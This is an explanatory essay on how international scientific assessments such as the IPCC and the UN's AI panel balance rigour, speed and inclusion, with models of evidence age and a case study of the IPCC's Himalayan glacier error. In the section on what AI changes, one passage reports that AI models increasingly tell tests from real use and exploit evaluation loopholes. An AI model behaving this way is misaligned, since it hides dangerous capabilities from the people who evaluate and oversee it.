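# Scientific rigour, speed and inclusion in international assessments of AI

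## What assessment bodies do, and why rigour, speed and inclusion conflict

An international scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, meant to inform policy. A panel, committee or project (an assessment body) gathers the research on a question, judges how reliable it is, and reports the result to governments. Governments have used such reviews for radiation since the 1950s and for climate change since 1988, and in 2023 they began to commission them for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments expect rigour, policy responsiveness and inclusion. Rigour means care in selecting, checking and reviewing evidence, and in stating how much confidence it deserves. Policy responsiveness means answering decision-makers' questions in time for their decisions. Inclusion means participation across countries, disciplines, languages and affected groups. Each of these aims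 takes time, money or access that the others also need.

Most of the relevant experience comes from five bodies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, produces reports that its member governments commission and scientists write. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) works in a similar way. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955, assesses exposure to ionising radiation and its effects. The International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members and must give governments a yearly report on the opportunities,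 risks and impacts of non-military AI.

### Research, advice and regulation

Assessors evaluate existing research rather than doing their own. In a fact sheet on the literature it uses, the IPCC (2024) explains that it conducts no research of its own, runs no models and takes no measurements of climate or weather. Its authors judge which studies are reliable, where the studies agree, and what nobody has yet studied.

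Advisers go further than assessors because they recommend a course of action. The UN has had both for AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the scientific panel describes an earlier High-Level Advisory Body as a temporary, policy-oriented group that advised the Secretary-General and ended its work in 2024 by proposing, among other things, a scientific panel. The panel that followed synthesises and analyses existing research. Unlike a regulator, it sets no rules and enforces no standards.

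Assessment bodies describe this position as "policy-relevant but not prescriptive". They set out evidence that bears on decisions without saying which decision to take. An author may write, for example, that developers' own safety tests miss certain faults and that outside testers would need deeper access to find them. Writing that governments should require that access would be prescriptive. *Policy relevance and neutrality*, a study of the IPCC, reports that critics consider the panel's work inevitably prescriptive, even if only tacitly. They have a point, since authors who examine one policy option and pass over another have already steered the reader. The rule is easier to apply to single sentences than to the effect of a whole report.

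### From mandate to publication

The IPCC (2013) describes its procedure in detail, and the stages are a useful guide to assessments in general. The first stage sets the mandate and scope. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate people for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree its schedule and budget. Next, the officers of the relevant working group select the authors, largely from nominations by governments and observer organisations. They look for a range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, gender balance, and at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries.

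The authors gather the evidence and write a first draft. They work mainly from peer-reviewed literature but may use other material, known as grey literature, if they can justify it. When scientists disagree and each view has significant support, the authors should present each view and the arguments for it. They should also state uncertainty in calibrated terms, based on how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees.

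The main text goes through two rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks and at least six. Governments and experts then comment on a revised draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who do not write or review the material they oversee. Their job, according to another IPCC (2024) fact sheet, is to make sure the authors deal with the comments. Government delegates then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, but accept the long chapters as a whole. After publication, the IPCC releases the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check which objections the authors accepted.

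Other bodies shorten or drop some of these stages. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but its writers kept full discretion over the content. The UN panel's findings likewise do not need UN approval.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) examined why some assessments change decisions while others go unread. They studied four fields: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that information needs to be credible, salient and legitimate in the eyes of its intended users. It is credible if they see it as scientifically sound, salient if it bears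 on a choice they have to make and reaches them when they are making it, and legitimate if they regard the process behind it as fair and attentive to their values and concerns.

An assessment can fail if it falls seriously short on any one of the three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the mid-1990s involved renowned scientists, but the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, its main audience, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The founders of the IPCC gave priority to peer review and the vetting of participants, and in its early years participants from developing countries began to object to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. A journal article by the same research team, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that science is more likely to influence action when its producers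 strengthen all three attributes together. The framework has since been used outside environmental assessment, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies a version of it to health.

Rigour, policy responsiveness and inclusion correspond only loosely to credibility, salience and legitimacy, because the aims describe what a body does, while the attributes are judgements that vary between audiences. Few ministers can check a statement of confidence for themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that people judge credibility indirectly, by who took part, whether interests seem to have shaped the result, and which organisations have been right before. People can therefore trust a careful report from an unknown group less than a weaker one by well-known contributors.

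Speed is only part of salience, because a prompt answer is of little use if it is at the wrong scale or addresses a question nobody is asking. Giving every region seats does not make a process fair if their members join after others have settled the outline.

### How the aims collide

*Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) collects examples of these conflicts from two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews. The participants were scientists and policymakers with long experience of biodiversity policy. Such a sample can show how a conflict works, but not how often it arises.

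Rigour conflicts with speed because every further round of review delays publication. The IPCC's minimum periods give reviewers a total of at least fourteen weeks for the two rounds on the main text, and authors need additional time to work on the comments. Speaking about peer-reviewed studies, one policymaker told the researchers, "We cannot wait for three years". But weak checking leaves an assessment open to criticism. Workshop participants recalled the unjustified projection in the IPCC's 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which gave the panel's opponents grounds to attack its peer review.

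A fixed political date can also leave less time for checking. The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, an international project on the economic value of nature, came under pressure to produce figures in euros before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. One interviewee found it hard at times to support what policymakers expected with science, but acknowledged that the pressure led to very relevant messages.

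Inclusion slows the work because more participants mean more to negotiate. Where a text needs consensus, each additional delegation or school of thought can delay agreement on a passage, and people with a vested interest can use a veto to stall. Recruiting widely also delays the start of the work. The General Assembly created the UN's AI panel on 26 August 2025, and an open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The members first met on 3 March 2026, about six months after the panel was created. Broad recruitment did not take up all of that time, but a chair who simply invited colleagues could have started much sooner.

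Rigour and inclusion conflict over whom to admit and how many views a report should carry. A body that keeps out officials, sceptics and unconventional experts to protect its scientific standing loses legitimacy with the people it excludes. If it lets them in, critics can portray the science as tainted by politics. Including many views can also make the results unwieldy. Sarkki and colleagues cite work by Girod and others on the scenarios that the IPCC uses to explore possible futures. The scenario developers gave priority to covering a wide range of conflicting views, to gain legitimacy, and ended up with many complex storylines. Girod's team argued that fewer, simpler scenarios would have been more credible and relevant, though they would have left out less typical viewpoints.

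### Where the aims support each other

These conflicts are common but not inevitable. In southwest Nebraska, Cash and colleagues found farmers, state officials and scientists building computer models of the aquifer that the region's farms depend on. The farmers and officials chose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the rate of depletion. Federal scientists contributed the modelling and a network of peer reviewers, and local technicians supplied readings from wells. This participation made the process fair, and it also gave the modellers data they needed and questions that users cared about. Several water districts in Texas had no close collaboration of this kind. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

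The Nebraska arrangement had been developing since the 1970s among people who shared one aquifer, so a global body with a deadline cannot easily copy it. But the same mechanism applies to a global assessment, because scientists from regions it would otherwise neglect may know things that the other authors do not.

Early delivery can also make room for rigour later. In the project on the economics of nature, the first clear messages gave the scientists standing with policymakers, which allowed them to be more cautious and more open about uncertainty afterwards. Sarkki and colleagues suggest that scientists learn when political decisions are due and show officials interim results, but they warn that officials may then commit to positions based on early, weaker evidence. Neither research team offers a general formula for the right balance.

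### What AI changes

AI makes each of these conflicts harder to manage, partly because it changes so quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a report's newest evidence is a year old, the latest systems can complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long as the systems it describes could. Top scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. An extra six months of review therefore leaves an assessment of AI far more outdated than it would an assessment of the climate.

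Much of the evidence is also private. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. They largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Another round of review does little good if reviewers cannot see the evidence behind a result. Company staff could help with that, but involving them would raise doubts about the assessment's independence.

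Even with full access, assessors would have no settled way to measure what AI models can do. A model may have memorised the published answers to a test. The leading models now score almost perfectly on many tests, so the results no longer show which model is more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. These problems also weaken the evidence from agreement among many studies, which assessors in other fields depend on. Such agreement is much less reassuring when the studies all rely on tests with the same flaw than when their methods fail in different ways.

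Rivalry between states is another source of conflict. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI admits no more than two members of any nationality, so these two countries fill four of its 40 seats. Nationality is an imperfect guide to what a person knows, but having a broad membership is a long way from having first-hand access to the most powerful models, and the panel expects national security concerns to restrict that access. Its report also contains a scientific argument for broad membership. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and assessors who read only English-language tests could easily miss this.

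Governments therefore face what both AI assessments call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they act on weak evidence, and if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that move too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel emphasises the risk of delay, warning that the evidence policymakers need may arrive only after the chance to act on it has passed. The two accounts are not independent, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report.

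Dickinson puts the dilemma slightly differently in *AI explained*, a UN News article about the panel's report, writing that the technology may already have changed by the time enough data exists. A faster assessment can help when sound evidence merely comes late, but if the evidence describes systems that have since been replaced, taking more time to check it may make the report better founded and less relevant.

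The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It points to tests that benchmark developers keep renewing, research on the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release. Researchers, companies and regulators do this work. Assessors do no experiments, but they can get a study to the officials who need it sooner and say how weak it is. They also face a version of the dilemma each time they decide when to stop collecting evidence and publish.

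## How long an assessment takes and how old its evidence becomes

A report's evidence cut-off is the date after which it takes in no new research, and its evidence age is the time between that date and when someone uses the report. The cut-off for the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change was 31 January 2021, more than three and a half years after work on the volume began. Governments approved it on 6 August. Speeding up the work is one way to keep evidence age down, but not the only one.

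### The 2021 climate report, stage by stage

The volume is the first of three main parts of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. The IPCC gives dates for the main stages of the volume's preparation, from the scoping meeting in Addis Ababa to the approval session, held online because of the pandemic.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and agreement on the outline | May to September 2017 | 4 months |
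| Recruiting authors and writing the first draft | September 2017 to April 2019 | 20 months |
| Expert review of the first draft | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | 8 weeks |
| Revision | June 2019 to March 2020 | 8 months |
| Expert and government review of the second draft | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | 14 weeks |
| Revision up to the evidence cut-off | June 2020 to 31 January 2021 | 8 months |
| Final draft | February to early May 2021 | 3 months |
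| Government comments on the summary | 4 May to 20 June 2021 | 7 weeks |
| Last changes and approval | 20 June to 6 August 2021 | 7 weeks |

The three comment periods totalled about 29 weeks, roughly an eighth of the 51 months. Recruiting, writing and revising took about three-quarters of the 51 months. According to Future Earth's *Report on IPCC plenary and the sixth assessment cycle* (2017), the IPCC was still calling for authors in early October 2017, five months after the scoping meeting.

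The workload explains much of this. By the IPCC's count, 234 authors worked on the volume, cited more than 14,000 references and received 78,007 review comments, or about 333 per author. They did this alongside their ordinary jobs. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) report in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the whole Sixth Assessment Report involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers.

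Each stage serves a different purpose. Scoping lets governments help choose the questions before writing begins. In the first review, outside experts can raise objections while the authors still have time to restructure a chapter. Governments join the second review, when the text is more settled. During the long revisions, the authors respond to the comments and incorporate papers that have appeared since the last draft.

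The IPCC's *Summary of the Changes to the AR6 Schedule* (2021) shows that the pandemic delayed the literature cut-off by four months, from 30 September 2020, and the approval session from mid-April to late July 2021. Because the two moved by similar amounts, the evidence was no older at publication than under the original plan. In a progress report to governments, the IPCC credited the later cut-off with bringing in many papers from cutting-edge research. It also acknowledged that the authors had to work for longer, at a time when many had extra difficulties at home or in their teaching. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) lists author drop-off among the themes in responses to a later survey.

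The last six months were spent mostly on the text and on getting governments to agree to it. After the first postponements, the IPCC (2020) set deadlines of 12 March 2021 for the chapters and 21 April for the summary for policymakers, and allowed five days for approval. The process eventually involved about 300 delegates and included eleven days of line-by-line negotiation, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible*. The IPCC released the report three days after the session ended. Third World Network reports a complaint that the IPCC's plan for the current cycle compresses every stage.

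### A simple model of evidence age

Let L be the time from the evidence cut-off to publication, and T the interval between one report and the next. On the day of publication the evidence is already L months old. It goes on ageing until the next report replaces it, by which time its age is L + T. If people consult the report at a steady rate throughout, the average evidence age is halfway between the two:

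average evidence age = L + T/2

Now suppose that the report describes a capability that doubles every d months. Dividing the average age by d gives the number of doublings that the average reader misses:

doublings missed = (L + T/2) / d

A common choice of d for AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites coverage of that update by the technology publication The Information, which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table also shows the result for seven months, METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025.

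| Publication pattern | L (months) | T (months) | Average evidence age (months) | Doublings missed, d = 3.6 | Doublings missed, d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC-like cycle | 6 | 94 | 53 | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Yearly report | 2.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Updates every four months | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The IPCC-like case uses the dates of the 2021 volume, whose predecessor came out in September 2013. The three cases are illustrations, not forecasts. 14.7 doublings would mean that the newest systems could complete tasks about 27,000 times as long as the systems in the report could. That number is not credible, because no one can assume that a trend measured over a few years will hold for so long. The calculation still shows that if AI were assessed on the IPCC's timetable, the assessment would describe an earlier technology for most of the time the assessment was in use.

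The number of doublings a reader has missed also varies widely around the average. If d is 3.6 months, someone who reads the yearly report on the day it comes out has missed 0.7 doublings, while someone who reads it just before the next edition has missed four. By then, the latest systems can complete tasks about 16 times as long as those the report describes.

Cutting L by a month lowers the average age by a month, while cutting T by a month lowers it by only half a month, but T is usually much longer. If the IPCC-like body eliminated all six months between cut-off and publication, the average age would fall from 53 months to 47. For a yearly report, publishing on the day of the cut-off, which is impossible, would lower the average age by 2.5 months, while publishing twice a year would lower it by three. Publishing more often therefore tends to help more than finishing faster, if the authors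 can manage the extra work. Special reports on single topics, such as the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, shorten the interval only for those topics.

The model leaves out two effects. Most people probably read an assessment in the weeks after it is published, which would make the real average age of the evidence lower. But a paper published just before the cut-off describes experiments from some months earlier, so the evidence is older than the model assumes.

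### What METR's time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure behind these doubling times, the 50% time horizon. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays people skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to carry out a large set of tasks, and records how long each task takes. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

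A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score nearly all of them.

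The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks can therefore change the doubling time by about a fifth. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans has less effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could, however, shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The model of evidence age needs only the doubling time, which is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are.

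The doubling time d may not stay constant. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic and concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can judge the estimate. If d halved, every figure for doublings missed would double.

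In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's benchmark exaggerates both how capable AI models are and how fast they are improving. He compares it with data on real research tasks inside AI companies, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are more than 30 times as long. The objection is serious for anyone forecasting the automation of research, but it matters less for evidence age, because performance on real tasks is changing quickly too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. An assessment with a March cut-off would therefore have given readers in October a figure half as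 high as the current estimate.

### Which findings age slowly

Some findings are about quantities that double every few months, but findings about how a harm comes about, or why a type of test misleads, can stay useful through several generations of models. For example, memorised answers will still inflate test scores next year, and developers will still have an interest in the results when they test their own systems.

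A finding that a model has completed a task remains true, but a finding that no model has yet managed it may be out of date after the next release. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports an example of the second kind from METR's November update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Authors who cite such a result should give its date, name the models and check it again just before publication. They can recheck slower-changing findings less often, which leaves scarce reviewing time for the results that need it.

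### When another round of review is worth the wait

The age of evidence is a reason to publish sooner, but an early report may contain mistakes that another round of review would have caught. The choice comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the extra round changes a conclusion that matters to a decision, V the value of that correction, and C the cost of the delay. The round is worthwhile if

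p × V > C

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. A further round takes two months, and each month of delay does 2 units of harm because officials have to act without the report, so the total harm from the delay, C, is 4. The round has a 10% chance of changing an important conclusion.

Suppose first that the decision is reversible. A government is choosing which AI tests to fund this year and can change the programme next year. A mistake would waste some money before anyone corrected it, so the correction is worth 20 units. The expected benefit of waiting is 10% of 20, or 2 units. That is less than the loss from waiting, so the authors should publish.

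In the irreversible case, the government must decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. If a correction is now worth 200 units, its expected benefit is 20, five times the loss from the delay, so the authors should wait. The round breaks even when the probability of a correction equals the loss from the delay divided by the value of a correction (C/V), which is 20% for the reversible decision and 2% for the irreversible one.

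An irreversible decision justifies more review only if the decision can wait for the assessment. If the developer is going to publish the weights in one month regardless, a two-month round of review has no value for that decision, because the correction will come too late. The delay also deprives officials of the report when they could still have used it.

Estimating p is the hard part in practice. It should fall with each round, because reviewers have fewer serious errors left to find. A body that keeps its drafts and review comments, as the IPCC does, could estimate p by counting how often past rounds changed a main conclusion rather than only improving the wording. The value of a correction should also include the trust the body would lose if the error were published, as the IPCC did over its mistaken date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers.

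### Using AI to read the literature

Writing and revising take most of the time, so tools that help authors with the literature could save some of it, and might also improve coverage. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites an estimate that the number of studies in the IPCC's first assessment report equalled 60% of the climate literature in a large bibliographic database, compared with about 15% for the sixth. Some of the fall may reflect careful selection, but it also raises the risk that authors overlook something important.

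Al Khourdajie describes each step in turn. Experts still set the question. Newer search tools match the meaning of a query, so they find papers that use different words for the same thing. In screening, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the sample how to sort the rest. Some programs keep learning as the experts work, and move the papers most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. Other software groups the selected papers by topic or traces who cites whom, which can reveal regions or subjects that few people have studied. One research team has built a continuously updated map of studies on climate policy.

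Screening has been measured for longer than any other step. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2015), in *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*, found that text mining could reduce the workload by 30% to 70%, though it sometimes missed 5% of the relevant studies. Those tools predate today's language models, so the figures are only a historical baseline. Still, missing 5% of 14,000 relevant papers would mean losing 700, and whether that matters depends on which papers they are. If the program tends to miss papers in certain languages or with unusual vocabulary, each assessment will underrepresent the same communities.

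Judging the evidence is harder to hand over to AI. Al Khourdajie wrote in September 2025 that AI tools could not appraise study quality or weigh conflicting results, and that even tools that cite sources sometimes misrepresent them. Models have improved a great deal since, but some of the weakness remains. Newsroom America notes that in the METR update of November 2026, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments differs from appraising climate studies, but both depend on judgement that a computer cannot easily check.

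In the IPCC's timetable, faster searching and screening would shorten the 20 months before the first review and the two long revisions, but not the reviewers' 29 weeks or the approval session. It could reduce L indirectly, because authors who can process new papers in days can set the cut-off closer to publication. They would then have to make sure that the late papers still received proper review, or the assessment would be more current but less rigorous.

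The strongest objections to having a machine write IPCC reports concern legitimacy more than accuracy. Buck and colleagues point out that producing the reports builds agreement as well as summarising research. Hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding by arguing over the text, and governments then agree on a summary that they rarely dispute in later climate negotiations. A machine might write a good synthesis and still weaken that agreement, because the people who must accept the result would have had less part in making it.

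The same researchers use four imagined futures, which they call thought experiments rather than predictions, to identify further risks. Limiting the IPCC's software to databases of peer-reviewed work could make it harder to include grey literature and Indigenous knowledge. Chatbots that restate a report might blur its graded statements of confidence. Groups with an agenda could also use AI to produce rival "shadow versions" from the same literature and accuse the IPCC of ignoring a better analysis. Keeping AI out of the IPCC would not prevent this, since outsiders will still have the tools.

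A ban on AI would also harm inclusion. Buck and colleagues suggest that authors from developing countries may find even basic help with translation and writing transformative, and that some people could see restrictions as a way for richer countries to keep control of the process. Al Khourdajie proposes that the IPCC could build and test its own tools or assess AI-made syntheses that others have published, with experts making the judgements in both roles. The second role is closer to what IPCC authors already do with other papers. A comprehensive policy on AI would need the consensus of member governments, and Buck and colleagues expect that this alone could be difficult.

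## Which evidence counts when peer review is slow

A late evidence cut-off only helps if assessors are allowed to use the newest research. Much of it has not yet been through peer review, in which a journal asks other experts to criticise a paper before publishing it. Assessors who exclude unreviewed work produce a report whose evidence is older than the cut-off date suggests, but those who include it have to check it themselves.

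### What journal reviewers check

A journal editor sends a submitted paper to experts in the same or a nearby field. These referees look for errors and weak methods, then recommend that the editor reject the paper, accept it or, most often, ask for revisions. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by a co-author of the IPCC's 2021 volume, says this process removes many errors of fact, logic and calculation. Peer review also keeps out a mass of self-published material that assessors would otherwise have to sift.

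Referees rarely repeat any part of a study. They rely on their own knowledge and assume the authors are honest. They may spot a wrong statistical test but miss an unreliable dataset, as happened with the Surgisphere study of Covid-19 patients, which three of its authors retracted in 2020. Their effort also varies, with reports ranging from a few lines of approval to several pages on methods and mathematics.

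Peer review and publication can take most of a year. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) submitted *Climate change prediction*, a study of bias in climate assessments, in December 2011, and the journal put it online more than ten months later, in November 2012. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a paper on AI capabilities that took as long would appear nearly three doublings after submission. This is only one example, and the conferences where computer scientists publish much of their work usually decide faster.

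Review of an assessment differs from review of a journal paper. Reviewers of an IPCC draft can propose changes but cannot reject it. Their main task is to make sure that the authors have considered all the relevant research and described the range of results accurately. Almost anyone with a relevant qualification may register as a reviewer, and the authors must answer every comment. According to *Peer Review*, people with no scientific affiliation occasionally found significant errors in the 2021 volume, though authors may give more weight to comments from senior scientists, whose names they can see. The three volumes of the Sixth Assessment Report drew 199,630 comments in all. Sending out the first draft of the 2021 volume and collecting the comments took about four months, and by then the authors had rewritten much of the text.

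A journal referee examines one study closely, while a reviewer of an assessment checks whether a chapter represents many studies fairly. Reviewing the assessment therefore cannot make up for missing peer review of its sources unless someone reads and judges those sources.

### The IPCC's rules for grey literature

Journals do not cover every question that governments ask. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an inquiry into the IPCC by an organisation of science academies, cites an analysis of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 report. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on impacts and adaptation, and 36% in the volume on reducing emissions. Assessing impacts, adaptation and emissions reductions also requires material such as company reports, energy statistics and the records of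 farmers' cooperatives.

The IPCC (2018) allows grey literature, including conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. The chapter team must review the quality and validity of each source before using it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and the rules exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications. If a source is not publicly or commercially available, the authors must supply a copy, which any reviewer can ask to see. The secretariat stores the copy after publication in case someone alleges an error.

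The rules exclude results based on where they appeared, not how good they are. They bar a careful measurement in a blog post but admit a poor one in an industry report if the authors miss its faults. The duty to examine each source therefore matters more than the exclusions, and the IPCC's best-known error came from neglecting that duty.

### How the year 2035 got into the 2007 report

In its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by putting their area at 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, down from 500,000. The glaciers actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres. The Independent reported that the ice would have had to melt about 25 times faster than experts expected in order to vanish by 2035.

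Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced the wording to its sources. A 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov projected that the total area of glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed the same areas with the year 2035, in an article about the Himalayas. The article also attributed the prediction that the glaciers would disappear to an unpublished study by another glaciologist, Syed Iqbal Hasnain, but that study contained nothing resembling the quotation.

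The IPCC's sentences and table of glacier retreat closely match the magazine's, including an arithmetic error in the table. The magazine had divided a retreat of 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121, which gave 135 metres a year rather than 23. But the IPCC cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which contained neither the error nor the figure of 500,000. Banerjee and Collins suggest that one author pasted the magazine's text as working notes, and that another added the WWF citation after a reviewer asked for more references. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

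Because the IPCC had kept the drafts and comments, the InterAcademy Council could see how the claim passed review. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised it. On the second draft David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had failed to clarify the point, but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research showing that some glaciers in the region were expanding. The authors replied that they could not obtain the papers, although other IPCC authors cited at least one of them. The government of India called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" and wanted it referenced or deleted. The authors cut the passage from the summary for policymakers but left the claim in the chapter.

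Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and lead author of the physical science volume, says he also warned the IPCC in 2006, before publication. So the panel had the expertise it needed and enough time for reviewers to find the problem, but nobody made the authors act on the comments. Another round of review would probably have produced more comments of the same kind, but anyone who spent an hour comparing the paragraph with its cited source would have found the mismatch.

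The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, nearly three years after publishing it. Graham Cogley, a geographer who helped trace the error, told MIT Technology Review that the process had "gone spectacularly wrong in this particular instance" but that the credibility of the whole should not suffer. A year later, according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, an extensive review had found no further substantial errors in the report.

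### What the inquiry recommended and what the IPCC adopted

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review, and its committee reported within about four months. It found the rules on grey literature adequate but poorly followed. For instance, authors were supposed to mark sources that had not been peer-reviewed, but the committee found few marked. It recommended clearer guidance on judging such sources, a list of unacceptable types, and proper marking. It also wanted review editors to use their authority and to summarise the most important objections to each chapter. Authors would have to answer those objections in detail but would not need to reply in writing to editorial comments.

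The IPCC had no rigorous conflict-of-interest policy. Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* reports that the committee also recommended one for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, including the chair.

The IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures in Kampala in November 2011, and by its next session it had a conflict-of-interest policy. The list of excluded sources meets one of the committee's requests. The committee also asked for marking, but the current rules put every source in the reference section and require no label. For the 2021 volume, authors still had to answer all comments. The leaders of the writing process still choose the review editors, although the committee had pointed out that editors chosen this way are not truly independent.

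The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors in May 2011. Anyone can report a suspected mistake to the secretariat. If the current leaders of the relevant working group and the original authors agree that there is an error, the authors draft a correction. If they need outside help, a team with at least two experts who did not draft the chapter has two months to propose a correction. Disputed cases go to an independent committee. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so nobody can use it to add later research. That suits a field where conclusions last for years, but an assessment of AI can fix outdated findings only through a new edition or an update.

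### The cost of leaving weak evidence out

The IPCC's 2007 assessment also had the opposite problem. In the decade before it, scientists had observed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models simulated. If the whole sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by several metres over centuries or millennia. The models could not reproduce the faster ice flow, and the first estimates from simpler methods were only starting to appear and had not yet passed peer review.

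Brysse and colleagues describe four choices open to the authors. They could use the models and explain their faults, or present several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was. They could publish what they could calculate and call it a probable lower bound. Or they could make the same calculation, assume that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant, and explain the omission. The authors chose the last option. Their projection, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, covered surface melting, mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

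Several of the authors later said that this was the best judgement possible at the time. That is a fair defence, because inventing a number would not have been rigorous either. But a range is easier to repeat than its caveat, and anyone planning a sea wall from the range alone would have missed the largest uncertainty. Calling the range a probable lower bound would have needed no more research and given readers a better idea of the risk. Ice loss has since become more important. Stokes, a glaciologist, reports that the ice sheets' contribution to sea level has quadrupled since the 1990s.

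### Whether assessors err towards caution

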